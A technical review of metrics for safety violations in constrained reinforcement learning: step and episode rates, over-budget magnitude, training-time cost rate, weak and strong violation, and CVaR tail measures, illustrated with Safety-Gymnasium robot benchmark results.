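Clustering lowers the any-unsafe-step rate but raises the over-budget rate. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, independent violations almost never push an episode over budget, while every run of 100 unsafe steps does. The policy with scattered violations therefore scores much worse on the any-unsafe-step rate (9.5% against 0.1%) and slightly better on the over-budget rate (practically 0% against 0.1%).

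A low per-step violation rate is compatible with a wide range of per-episode rates. USL's published rate of 0.63% on the speed-limit task averages 6.3 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. If violations were independent, 99.8% of such episodes would contain at least one. If they came in runs of 100 steps, with one run per affected episode, only 6.3% would. Speeding probably lasts for several steps at a time, so independence is a poor assumption here, but the step rate alone doesn't measure how clustered the violations are.

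In the power plant study, the reported metric also differs from the safety requirement. Sun and colleagues want to limit the probability that the plant leaves its safe range at any point in an episode. To make this trainable, they use the expected number of unsafe steps as an upper bound on that probability. They then report the share of time in violation, which is 0.15%. In an episode of 2,250 steps, that is about 3.4 steps, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The same share could come from one of the 30 test episodes being in violation for 4.5% of its length, or from all 30 being in violation for 0.15%. A count of the episodes with violations would distinguish these cases.

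The share of episodes with a violation also depends on episode length. If every step independently has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation, 2.0% of 200-step episodes contain at least one, compared with 18.1% of 2,000-step episodes. A robot can therefore appear nine times as dangerous in the longer episodes, even though its risk per step is the same.

Calculating the step rate in a moving window can expose clusters of unsafe steps without relying on episode boundaries. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies environments that change while the agent is acting, reports the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. If 1,000 of a million steps are unsafe, the overall rate is 0.1%. The peak rate is also 0.1% if the unsafe steps are evenly spaced, but 100% if they are consecutive. The paper also measures the rate over the first 1,000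 steps after a change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it, to separate initial failures from those that persist.

### How far over the budget?

An episode with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 500 add equally to the over-budget rate. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore report a violation magnitude as well, which they define as the average excess among the episodes that exceed the budget:

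magnitude = (1/Nᵥ) Σ (Cᵢ − d), summed over the Nᵥ episodes with Cᵢ > d.

Multiplying the over-budget rate by the magnitude gives the mean excess over all episodes, which *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports. Ray and colleagues' normalised violation instead uses the excess of the average cost over the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy whose episodes cost 0 or 50 equally often has a normalised violation of zero, but its over-budget rate is 50%, its magnitude is 25 and its mean excess is 12.5.

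The magnitude can rise when a policy becomes safer, so comparing magnitudes alone can favour the policy with more violations. Suppose that 10 of 100 episodes exceed the budget, eight by 2 and two by 40. The magnitude is 96/10 = 9.6. If further training brings the eight mild cases within the budget and changes nothing else, the magnitude rises to 40, even though the over-budget rate falls from 10% to 2% and the mean excess across all 100 episodes falls from 0.96 to 0.80.

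This may explain a result from training on the swimming robot. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the older multiplier in TRPO with their own, the over-budget rate fell from 35.43% to 11.30%, but the magnitude rose from 1.78 to 2.44. Under their definition, the mean excess fell from 0.63 to 0.28.

However, some of their other figures do not fit that definition. For a racing car that has to press buttons, they give TRPO-Lagrangian a violation rate of 87.31%, a magnitude of 33.07 and an average cost of 57.34. Under that definition, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.8731 × 33.07 = 53.9, even if every other episode used the full budget of 25. The figures fit if the magnitude is averaged over all episodes, with those within the budget counted as zero. If the same is true for the swimming robot, its mean excess over all episodes rose from 1.78 to 2.44, and its mean excess in over-budget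 episodes rose from about 5 to about 22. The new multiplier would then have made violations rarer but much more severe.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* gives a clearer case of violations becoming less frequent but larger. It tests a network that adapts to new tasks using the record of its earlier episodes, and a version called A-Lag that adds a multiplier during testing. On a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18.4% of episodes and the original network in 35.6%. Both had a mean excess of about 2.2 across all episodes, because A-Lag's violations averaged about 12 over the budget and the original network's about 6.

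Switching on A-Lag's multiplier lowered its over-budget rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised its mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23. Fewer mild violations would have lowered the mean excess, so severe violations must have become larger or more common. On a two-legged running robot, A-Lag instead went over budget more often than the original network (in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%), but by about 13 each time rather than 20. Its average cost was also lower.

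Time rates need a measure of violation size for the same reason. Sun and colleagues report the mean distance by which temperatures passed their limits. Raising the fixed penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the time in violation by 75% but the mean distance by only 61%, which suggests the remaining violations were larger on average.

### Matching the rate to the harm

Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a limit on cumulative cost over an episode suits energy consumption and overuse of resources, whereas avoiding accidents and damage requires a limit at every step. The same distinction can guide the choice of violation rate.

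When harm builds up with exposure, the step or time rate is the natural choice, together with a measure of how large the violations are. In the power plant, repeated temperature swings stress components and can make them fail, so it matters how long and how far the temperature goes outside the limits. If engineers know how much exposure a component can bear in one episode, the over-budget rate measures how often the policy exceeds that amount.

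The any-unsafe-step rate is more useful for events that should never happen, such as hitting a person. A step rate can make such events look negligible, because a collision that lasts one step in a 1,000-step episode adds only 0.1 percentage points to that episode's rate. The any-unsafe-step rate is less useful for comparing policies that are all far from safe. A robot that breaks the speed limit once per episode and one that breaks it 950 times per episode both score 100%.

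An algorithm trained for one kind of requirement may also do badly on another. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents under a survival constraint based on individual steps, then checks them against Safety-Gymnasium's cumulative budget of 25. On a task where a car presses buttons, a version with a fixed penalty weight either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two requirements and does not count it as a failure at survival.

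Some harms can occur only in particular situations. A robot can drop an object only after picking it up, so a robot that rarely picks anything up will have a low violation rate even if it is clumsy. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing violations by the number of times a safety rule came into play, such as the number of grasps. It also divides the number of steps spent in violation by the same count, because a pass-or-fail record does not show how long an unstable grasp lasted or whether it happened again. Suppose that, over 50 episodes each, one robot makes 100 grasps and drops 10 objects, while another makes 10 grasps and drops 3. The second robot drops fewer objects per episode (0.06 against 0.2) but a larger share of the objects it picks up (30% against 10%).

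## How much harm is done during training?

A policy can meet its cost budget at the end of training after exceeding it many times earlier. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run without breaking a speed limit. The final policies had an average cost of 22.46, within the budget of 25. When they repeated the training to log more detail, the cost was over budget in 38.7% of the logged updates.

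### When training harm matters

Whether those violations matter depends on where the agent learns. In a simulator, a robot can drive through hazards thousands of times without hurting anyone, so a designer mainly needs the final policy to be safe. On real equipment or among people, every unsafe step during training can cause damage or injury, even if the final policy is safe.

Ray and colleagues note that most successes of reinforcement learning have come in simulation. They expect training to move into the real world for problems that involve people or very complex systems, because these are hard to simulate accurately. During such training, a robot could injure someone, a controller could damage a power grid, or a question-answering system could give false information about a medical emergency.

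An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid violations entirely, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*). Without further assumptions, the practical aim is to keep the harm small and make it stop soon.

Costs during training can be informative even in a simulator. If the cost keeps swinging above and below the budget, whether the final policy meets the budget depends on when training stops. In a simulator, the designer can save policies along the way, test them all and keep a good one.

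### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues measure training harm by the cost rate:

ρ = (sum of all costs in training)/(number of training steps)

If a robot trains for 10 million steps and spends 400,000 of them in hazards, its cost rate is 0.04, or 4%. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length T gives the average episodic cost over the whole of training, so the average training episode meets the budget if

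ρT ≤ d.

With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the cost rate must be at most 2.5%. The robot in the example averaged a cost of 40 per episode, so it exceeded the budget over training as a whole.

Ray and colleagues call this choice of metric "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate is also easier to interpret than a total and allows some comparison between runs of different lengths. They prefer to count all cost, including the part below the budget, because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk.

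They also want the measure to cover everything the agent did in training, rather than its behaviour in separate tests. The two can differ greatly because agents usually vary their actions randomly while learning, and experimenters often switch this randomness off for tests. An agent could therefore drive safely in every test and still hit obstacles between tests.

The Safety Gym results show that algorithms can rank differently on the safety of the final policy and on harm during training. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower normalised violation than PPO-Lagrangian at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026), but a higher normalised cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). The normalised cost rate is an algorithm's cost rate divided by that of unconstrained PPO. With three seeds per environment, differences this small could be due to chance. The larger gap to CPO, whose normalised cost rate was 0.646, is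 better evidence that the Lagrangian methods were safer during training as well as at the end.

As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a much longer run can "average away" early harm in the cost rate. Suppose a robot has an average cost of 100 in its first 1,000 episodes and 20 in every later one, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Its cost rate is 6% after 2,000 episodes and 2.5%, exactly on target, after 16,000. The extra 14,000 episodes did not undo any of the early harm, and they added 280,000 unsafe steps. Reporting the total cost next to the cost rate would make this visible.

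They also admit that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run with constant cost, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable. They still consider the cost rate a good measure on balance. Researchers who want to penalise such swings count only the cost above the budget.

### Weak and strong violation

Theoretical work on learning describes performance by regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of a target over many episodes. For safety, the target is the budget. Let πₖ be the policy in episode k and C(πₖ) its expected cost. Over K episodes, the two versions of constraint regret are:

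weak violation = Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

strong violation = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak version, an episode below the budget cancels an equal excess in another episode. The strong version gives no credit for staying below the budget, so it is the same as the cumulative violation. (Müller and colleagues write safety as a reward that must stay above a threshold, which reverses the signs but not the meaning. With several constraints, they use the one with the largest total.)

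Suppose an agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 50 and one with an expected cost of 0, and the budget is 25. Over 100 episodes, the 50 unsafe ones each add 25 to the weak violation and the 50 safe ones each subtract 25, so the total is 0. The strong violation is 50 × 25 = 1,250. If the observed costs match the expected ones and episodes last 1,000 steps, the total cost is 2,500 over 100,000 steps. This is a cost rate of 2.5%, which matches the budget of 25 per episode.

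The table compares this run with three others of 100 episodes:

| Expected cost in each episode | Cost rate | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.5% | −2,000 | 0 |
| Always 25 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 0 in turn | 2.5% | 0 | 1,250 |
| 125 in the first 20, then 0 | 2.5% | 0 | 2,000 |

For episodes of equal length, the weak violation is K(ρT − d), so it is zero exactly when the cost rate is on target. An on-target cost rate therefore allows the same cancellation as a weak violation of zero. The strong violation distinguishes the last three runs but gives the first two the same score, although one had five times the cost of the other. A designer who believes that every unsafe step does harm needs the cost rate as well. If the budget marks a level below which no damage occurs, the strong violation is the better measure.

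Return also has a weak and a strong regret, both measured against the best feasible policy. That policy might earn 20, while in the alternating run the unsafe policy earns 30 and the overcautious one earns 10. The weak return regret is then also zero, so the run looks perfect on both weak measures, even though the agent was unsafe in half of its episodes and never used the best feasible policy. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle, where driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

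Strong violation uses expected cost, so episodes above and below the limit can still cancel out within a single policy. For example, a policy whose episodes cost 0 or 50 equally often has a strong violation of zero. An agent that uses this policy throughout could produce the same list of observed costs as one that alternates between two policies. Telling them apart requires running each policy several times. If each policy runs only once, applying the formula to observed costs counts random variation as violation.

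### Why cost oscillates

The alternating run is an extreme case of an oscillation that happens in practice with Lagrangian methods. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the budget. The high multiplier then makes the agent overcautious and pushes the cost below the budget, and the multiplier starts to fall. It is lowest when the cost has climbed back to the budget, so the cost overshoots again.

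Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the shape of the objective. For a fixed policy with average cost c and budget d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c). This is a straight line in λ, so the solution is zero if the cost is below the budget and the maximum permitted value if it is above. With a budget of 25, a cost of 24.9 leads to no penalty and a cost of 25.1 to the largest one, even if the estimates of cost are perfect. Most algorithms move the multiplier gradually, but the policy changes at the same time, so the cost can oscillate around the budget.

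The average over many such policies can still converge to the right answer. Müller and colleagues say this is why earlier theory for efficient Lagrangian algorithms guaranteed only a small weak violation. A designer could use the average by picking a past policy at random for each episode, but about half of those policies might be unsafe.

Their own algorithm adds two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero. In terms of cost, the multiplier's update becomes

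λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − d),

limited to a range from zero to a fixed maximum. Here η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the two added terms. With τ = 0, this is the ordinary update. With τ above zero, the multiplier stops rising once the excess cost has fallen to τλ, which happens before the cost is back at the budget. The penalty therefore starts to ease earlier, and the swings die down.

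This introduces a small bias, because the multiplier settles where C(π) = d + τλ, which puts the cost slightly over the budget d. For example, with τ = 0.1 and a multiplier of 5, the cost would settle 0.5 above the budget. Müller and colleagues control this bias by choosing a smaller τ for longer runs. A designer can also train against a slightly tighter budget.

### What the theory guarantees

Müller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's strong violation and strong return regret over K episodes are each at most of order K^0.93. The proof covers environments with finite numbers of states and actions in which some policy meets every constraint with a margin. Because K^0.93 grows more slowly than K, the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, as does the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any given amount. In the alternating run, by contrast,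 the strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the share of unsafe episodes stays at half.

The bound on the average excess falls only as K^−0.07, where K is the number of episodes, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In experiments the algorithm did better than the bound, but not with the settings from the proof, which needed many episodes to show any benefit. The reported results therefore use the best of six settings tested for each algorithm.

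The test environment had five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Müller and colleagues generated it at random but made reward and safety conflict, since otherwise an agent could satisfy the constraint easily and no oscillation would occur. Over five runs, the ordinary Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the new algorithm's violations died down. But the ordinary algorithm scored better on weak regret, so a researcher who used only the weak measures would have preferred the less safe algorithm. A larger learning rate made the ordinary algorithm's oscillations faster but no smaller.

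*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the bound to order √T, where T is the number of episodes. Halving the bound on the average excess now takes only four times as many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the total excess after 10,000 episodes falls from about 5,200 to 100. An algorithm by Efroni and colleagues had already achieved order √T in 2020, but it has to solve large linear programs, which Stradi and colleagues describe as highly inefficient in practice.

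Stradi and colleagues set the multiplier to zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and to a large fixed number otherwise. Yu and colleagues want to remove this abrupt switching, but an algorithm that switches can still keep the strong violation small. Stradi and colleagues update the policy with a method designed for rewards that change unpredictably, as the penalised reward does whenever the multiplier switches. The designer must specify in advance how far below the limits the safest policy can stay, and may not know this for a new environment.

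Neither proof covers the neural networks that researchers train on robot benchmarks. For those, the harm done in training has to come from measurements.

### Learning speed and violations in CRAX

For the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues calculate a cumulative violation from the cost curve of each training run:

CRAX cumulative violation = (average over training of max(0, cost − d))/d

A score of 0 means the cost never exceeded the budget, and 0.5 means the average excess over training was half the budget. The run that alternates between 50 and 0 would score 0.5, and the one with all its cost in the first 20 episodes would score 0.8. Dividing by the length of training makes runs easier to compare but brings back the dilution problem. In the earlier example of a robot whose cost falls from 100 to 20 after 1,000 episodes, the score would drop from 1.5 after 2,000 episodes to about 0.19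 after 16,000.

They pair this with reward efficiency, which is the average return over training divided by the best final return of any safe algorithm on the same task. An algorithm that learns a good policy early scores close to 1, while one that reaches the same return only at the end scores lower. The score depends on which algorithms are compared, since adding a safe one with a higher final return than the current best would lower the other algorithms' scores.

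Tomilin and colleagues report both measures for four algorithms on the eight Level 1 tasks, with ten seeds each. P3O, which ranked first on final scores in the most environments, had the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where violations occurred, except one in which the robot circles a fixed point. On the humanoid speed-limit task, it exceeded the budget of 25 by more than 25 on average. P3O could therefore be a good choice for training in a simulator but a poor one on a real robot.

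On the humanoid task, P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID all exceeded the budget during training but ended within it, so their final scores don't show the violations. FOCOPS never exceeded the budget, but it barely learned the task, so this is weak evidence that it is good at avoiding harm.

Faster learning did not always come with more violations. FOCOPS was the most efficient algorithm on the robot arm, goal and box-pushing tasks, but P3O had more cumulative violation on them. PPOPID, which uses a more responsive multiplier to reduce violations, violated less than PPOLag on every task where either had any violations, and its mean efficiency was only slightly lower. The two algorithms' final results were close, so they differ mainly in their training curves.

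On two of the eight tasks, the low ceiling and the path with hazards, no algorithm ever exceeded the budget. Even unconstrained PPO ended within it on both, so a score of zero there means little. The box-pushing and circling tasks are more informative because all four algorithms had noticeable violations on them. Tomilin and colleagues explain that these violations occur because the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

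The formula uses the "evaluated" episodic cost at each point in training. If this cost comes from separate test episodes, it measures how safe the successive policies were, which can differ from how much harm the agent did while exploring. For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend counting the costs in the agent's actual experience.

### How often and for how long?

A cumulative violation does not distinguish many short violations from a few long ones. *CSPO* therefore reports how often training is over budget and how long it takes to recover. The paper's algorithm, also called CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrangian method only while the cost is over budget. The correction accounts for how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy, and it takes effect before the multiplier builds up.

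The paper defines three measures using the average cost and return in each training epoch:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost over budget, counted only after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

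Each run has 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, or 10 million steps in total. The violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, which is 150 epochs or 3 million steps. It is useful for judging whether an algorithm is stable once it has learned the basics, but it does not measure all the harm done in training. A run that was over budget throughout the first 150 epochs and never again would have a violation frequency of 0%.

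The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian on four of the paper's nine tasks. The figures are averages over seeds, and the budget is 25:

| Task | Violations, CSPO | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Time to safety, CSPO | Time to safety, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 66.4 | 111.6 | 3.1 epochs | 7.1 epochs |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 104.0 | 82.6 | 3.7 epochs | 5.1 epochs |
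| Ant, speed limit | 122.6 | 122.0 | 5.2 epochs | 14.0 epochs |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 101.0 | 140.4 | 4.9 epochs | 9.7 epochs |

*CSPO* does not give a unit for its violation counts, but they are probably counts of epochs over budget. If they were counts of separate stretches over budget, PPO-Lagrangian's 111.6 violations on the goal task, at 7.1 epochs each, would take up about 790 epochs, more than the 500 in a run. It is also unclear which part of the run the counts cover. PPO-Lagrangian's 122 violations on Ant would be 35% of the last 350 epochs or 24% of all 500.

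On Ant, the two algorithms had almost the same number of violations, but PPO-Lagrangian took nearly three times as long to recover from each. Fourteen epochs are about 280,000 training steps with an over-budget policy. On the button task, CSPO recovered faster but had more violations in total, so it must have gone over budget more often. A designer who can stop training and inspect the robot after each violation might prefer fewer, longer violations. If damage builds up while the cost stays high, quick recovery is more valuable.

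A short time to safety also doesn't guarantee fewer violations overall. CUP, an algorithm that improves the policy and then moves it back towards the budget, took 6.3 epochs to recover on the humanoid task, compared with 4.9 for CSPO, but it had 36 violations, about a third as many as CSPO.

None of these three measures includes the size of the excess, so a quick recovery from a very large violation scores the same as an equally quick recovery from a small one. The reward preservation ratio becomes unstable when returns are close to zero. On a task where a car presses buttons, CSPO's average reward preservation was 1.005, but the standard deviation across seeds was 0.347. Its final return was only 0.70, so small changes in return had a large effect on the ratio.

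Yu and colleagues count violations over the complete training log and also report the average excess, with updates below the budget counted as zero. They compare PPO-Lagrangian with their own algorithm, PPO-SDLA, which replaces the abrupt switch in the multiplier with a smooth response. Walker2d is a two-legged robot with a speed limit:

| Task | Algorithm | Updates over budget | Average excess |
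|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant | PPO-SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d | PPO-SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 |

Dividing the average excess by the share of updates over budget gives the typical size of a violation. On Ant, this was about 8.4 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2.7 for PPO-SDLA, so PPO-SDLA's violations were smaller as well as rarer. Its final return was almost the same, at 3,200 against 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian.

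The log also records that the cost crossed the budget in 5.2% of updates for PPO-Lagrangian on Ant. If half of these crossings were upwards, each violation lasted about 15 updates on average. *CSPO* reports a similar duration, 14 epochs, for the same algorithm and task, which suggests that slow recovery is typical of PPO-Lagrangian on Ant.

PPO-SDLA can start to penalise cost before the budget is exceeded. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start at half the budget, so some of the improvement might come from the earlier penalty alone. Yu and colleagues tested this with a simpler variant that also starts at half the budget but does not adapt to the current average cost. On Ant, the variant was over budget in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for PPO-SDLA, so the earlier penalty alone does not explain the result. On a swimming robot, the variant was over budget in 74.1%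 of updates and PPO-SDLA in 27.1%, even though PPO-SDLA's final cost there averaged 20.39, comfortably within the budget.

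## What do average costs hide about severe and rare harm?

Suppose a robot's ten test episodes have eight costs of 0, one of 60 and one of 140. The average is 20, so the policy meets a budget of 25. But two of the ten episodes exceed the budget, an over-budget rate of 20%, and their average cost is 100. The worst episode's cost is more than five times the budget.

### What a met budget guarantees

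Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, limits how many costly episodes are possible for a given average. For a cost C that is never negative and any level x above zero,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C]/x.

If a share p of episodes cost at least x, those episodes alone add at least px to the average. So if the average is 25, at most 10% of episodes can cost 250 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000, the highest cost possible in a 1,000-step episode.

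These limits are weak, but the average alone can't provide better ones. For example, a policy that costs 250 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest averages exactly 25. The guarantee is almost worthless for small excesses, since up to 96% of episodes can cost 26 without raising the average above 25.

The same reasoning applies to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which can be at most ten times the overall average. A budget of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth to average as much as 250. A designer who controls only the overall average would have to cut the budget to 2.5 to guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25.

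Some trained policies come close to these limits. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested CPO's final policies on the Point goal task with a budget of 25. The average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. With an overall average of 19, the worst tenth can average at most 190.

### Chance constraints, CVaR and worst-case cost

Three kinds of metric describe the costly episodes directly. A chance constraint limits the probability of going over budget:

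P(C > d) ≤ δ.

The matching metric is the over-budget rate. With δ = 10%, the policy passes if at least 90% of its episodes are within budget. Wachi and colleagues note that because the optimisation is difficult, algorithms rarely enforce such constraints directly and usually rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

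CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Here Q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, so Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the result is the average of the ten highest costs.

Worst-case cost is the highest cost the policy can incur in any episode. Limiting it means requiring every episode to stay within budget. Researchers can report only the highest cost they observed in testing, and a longer test may reveal a higher one.

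The table applies these metrics to four invented policies, each with 100 test episodes and an average cost of 20:

| Episode costs | Over-budget rate | CVaR, worst 10% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 0, 20 of 100 | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 90 of 0, 10 of 200 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 90 of 0, 9 of 120, 1 of 920 | 10% | 200 | 920 |
| 98 of 0, 2 of 1,000 | 2% | 200 | 1,000 |

The over-budget rate ignores the size of each excess, so the policy with two episodes of 1,000 ranks best of the four. CVaR reflects the size but averages within the tail, so ten episodes of 200 get the same score as two of 1,000 and eight of 0. The highest cost distinguishes these two policies, but it doesn't show how often such an episode happens.

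CVaR can also be low when a disaster is much rarer than α. If one episode in 1,000 costs 1,000 and the others cost 0, the worst 10% average 10, well within a budget of 25. A smaller α would raise the CVaR but require many more test episodes.

If CVaR is within the budget, the overall average is too, and at most a share α of episodes can exceed the budget. A policy can meet both of these conditions and still have a CVaR above the budget. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the Point goal task, training one policy for each number. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, so the policy would pass a chance constraint with δ = 10%. Its CVaR for the worst 10% was 116.2, so the six over-budget episodes had an average cost of at least 177. With one hazard, more episodes were over budget (10%), but the CVaR was 40.9.

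Readers also have to check how a paper defines α. Tetteh and Fleming use 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes, while other papers write 0.9 for the same thing.

A second difference matters when many episodes cost exactly 0. Some papers, including the one by Eckel and colleagues, define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above a percentile. In the ten-episode example, the worst half consists of 140, 60 and three zeros, which average 40. But the 50th percentile is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the second definition, applied literally, averages all ten episodes and gives 20.

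### When a crash costs as much as a graze

All of these metrics are computed from the episodic cost, so none can reflect a difference in severity that the cost function leaves out. Suppose that every unsafe step costs 1. One robot hits a wall at full speed in 10% of its episodes, for one step each time. Another never crashes but grazes the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode. The first robot has an average cost of 0.1, and its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes and its highest cost are both 1. The second robot scores 20 on all three, so these metrics rate it as less safe than the robot that crashes. Both have an over-budget rate of zero.

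One remedy is to make crashes cost more. If a crash costs 100 and nothing else adds to the cost, the choice of metric determines how many crashes a budget of 25 allows:

| Requirement | Episodes that may contain a crash |
|---|---|
| Average cost ≤ 25 | 25% |
| At most 10% of episodes over budget | 10% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% ≤ 25 | 2.5% |
| Every episode ≤ 25 | None |

The figure of 100 is a judgement that one crash is as bad as 100 steps of grazing, and a designer may have no good basis for it. With separate costs, the designer doesn't need to compare the two harms and could set a limit on each, such as an average of 25 steps of grazing per episode and a crash in at most one episode in 1,000. In the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, the cost is a sum of yes-or-no signals for different kinds of violation, so researchers could report each signal as well as the total.

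### How bad are the worst episodes of standard algorithms?

Most papers report average cost only, so Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail themselves. They trained five algorithms with average-cost constraints on the Point goal task, usually with three seeds. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time and without the random variation in actions used for exploration. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of all cost that came from the worst tenth of episodes:

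| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Share of cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |

CPO has by far the lowest average cost and is the only algorithm within the budget of 25. But the tail of its cost distribution is worse than that of three algorithms whose average costs are more than twice as high.

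On a task in which the Point robot pushes a box, another algorithm had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2, but the true ratio can't exceed 10, so the excess must come from rounding. A ratio this close to the limit means that practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. The return was −0.1, so the robot made no progress on the task. Perhaps it usually stayed on safe ground but occasionally got stuck in a hazard.

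These results show that a policy can meet an average cost budget and still have very high costs in the tail, but in the navigation tasks the policies that did so had barely learned the task. The policies with high returns exceeded the budget on average as well as in the tail, so average cost alone would have been enough to reject them.

### Does training on the tail help?

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is a version of SAC-Lagrangian that constrains CVaR instead of average cost. It trains a network, the cost critic, to predict the distribution of future costs, and the penalty depends on the worst part of that distribution.

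McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two algorithms in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2 if it is unguarded and 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. With a 10% chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of

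0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8.

The short route's average cost is within the budget of 5 and even below the cost of the long route. But the worst 5% of trips by the short route all cost 20, so a CVaR constraint at that level rules it out.

SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs, which its constraint allows. WCSAC found the long route in only 30% of runs and got stuck in the rest, taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overcautious exploration, in which the agent overestimates the cost of the long route and doesn't try it enough to correct the estimate. Their algorithm, ORAC, adds a bonus for trying actions with uncertain outcomes, and it found the long route in 80% of runs. A low CVaR can therefore mean either that the agent found a safe way to do the task or that it didn't complete the task.

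They also tested the algorithms on shortened versions of two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 400 steps per episode, a budget of 10 and ten seeds. WCSAC and ORAC trained on the CVaR of the worst 25% of episodes:

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Reaching goals | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Reaching goals | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
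| Pressing buttons | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Pressing buttons | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Pressing buttons | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On the goal task, training WCSAC on CVaR reduced the tail cost by about two-thirds and the return by less than a tenth. On the button task, it reduced the tail cost by a similar proportion, but the return fell by almost a third.

However, SAC-Lagrangian broke even its own constraint, with average costs well above 10, so WCSAC is being compared with an algorithm that did not do what it was designed to do. The average cost also fell proportionally more than the tail cost. On the goal task, CVaR was 2.0 times the average for SAC-Lagrangian and 2.7 times for WCSAC. A tighter budget on average cost might have produced a similar improvement.

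Tetteh and Fleming lowered the average-cost budget used in training from 25 to 10 or 5 on two speed-limit tasks, then checked whether the worst tenth of episodes averaged 25 or less. SAC-Lagrangian met this limit on both tasks with one of the lower budgets. PPO-Lagrangian met it on one task with a budget of 5, but did not meet it on the other with any tested budget. Each setting had only one training run, so the results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

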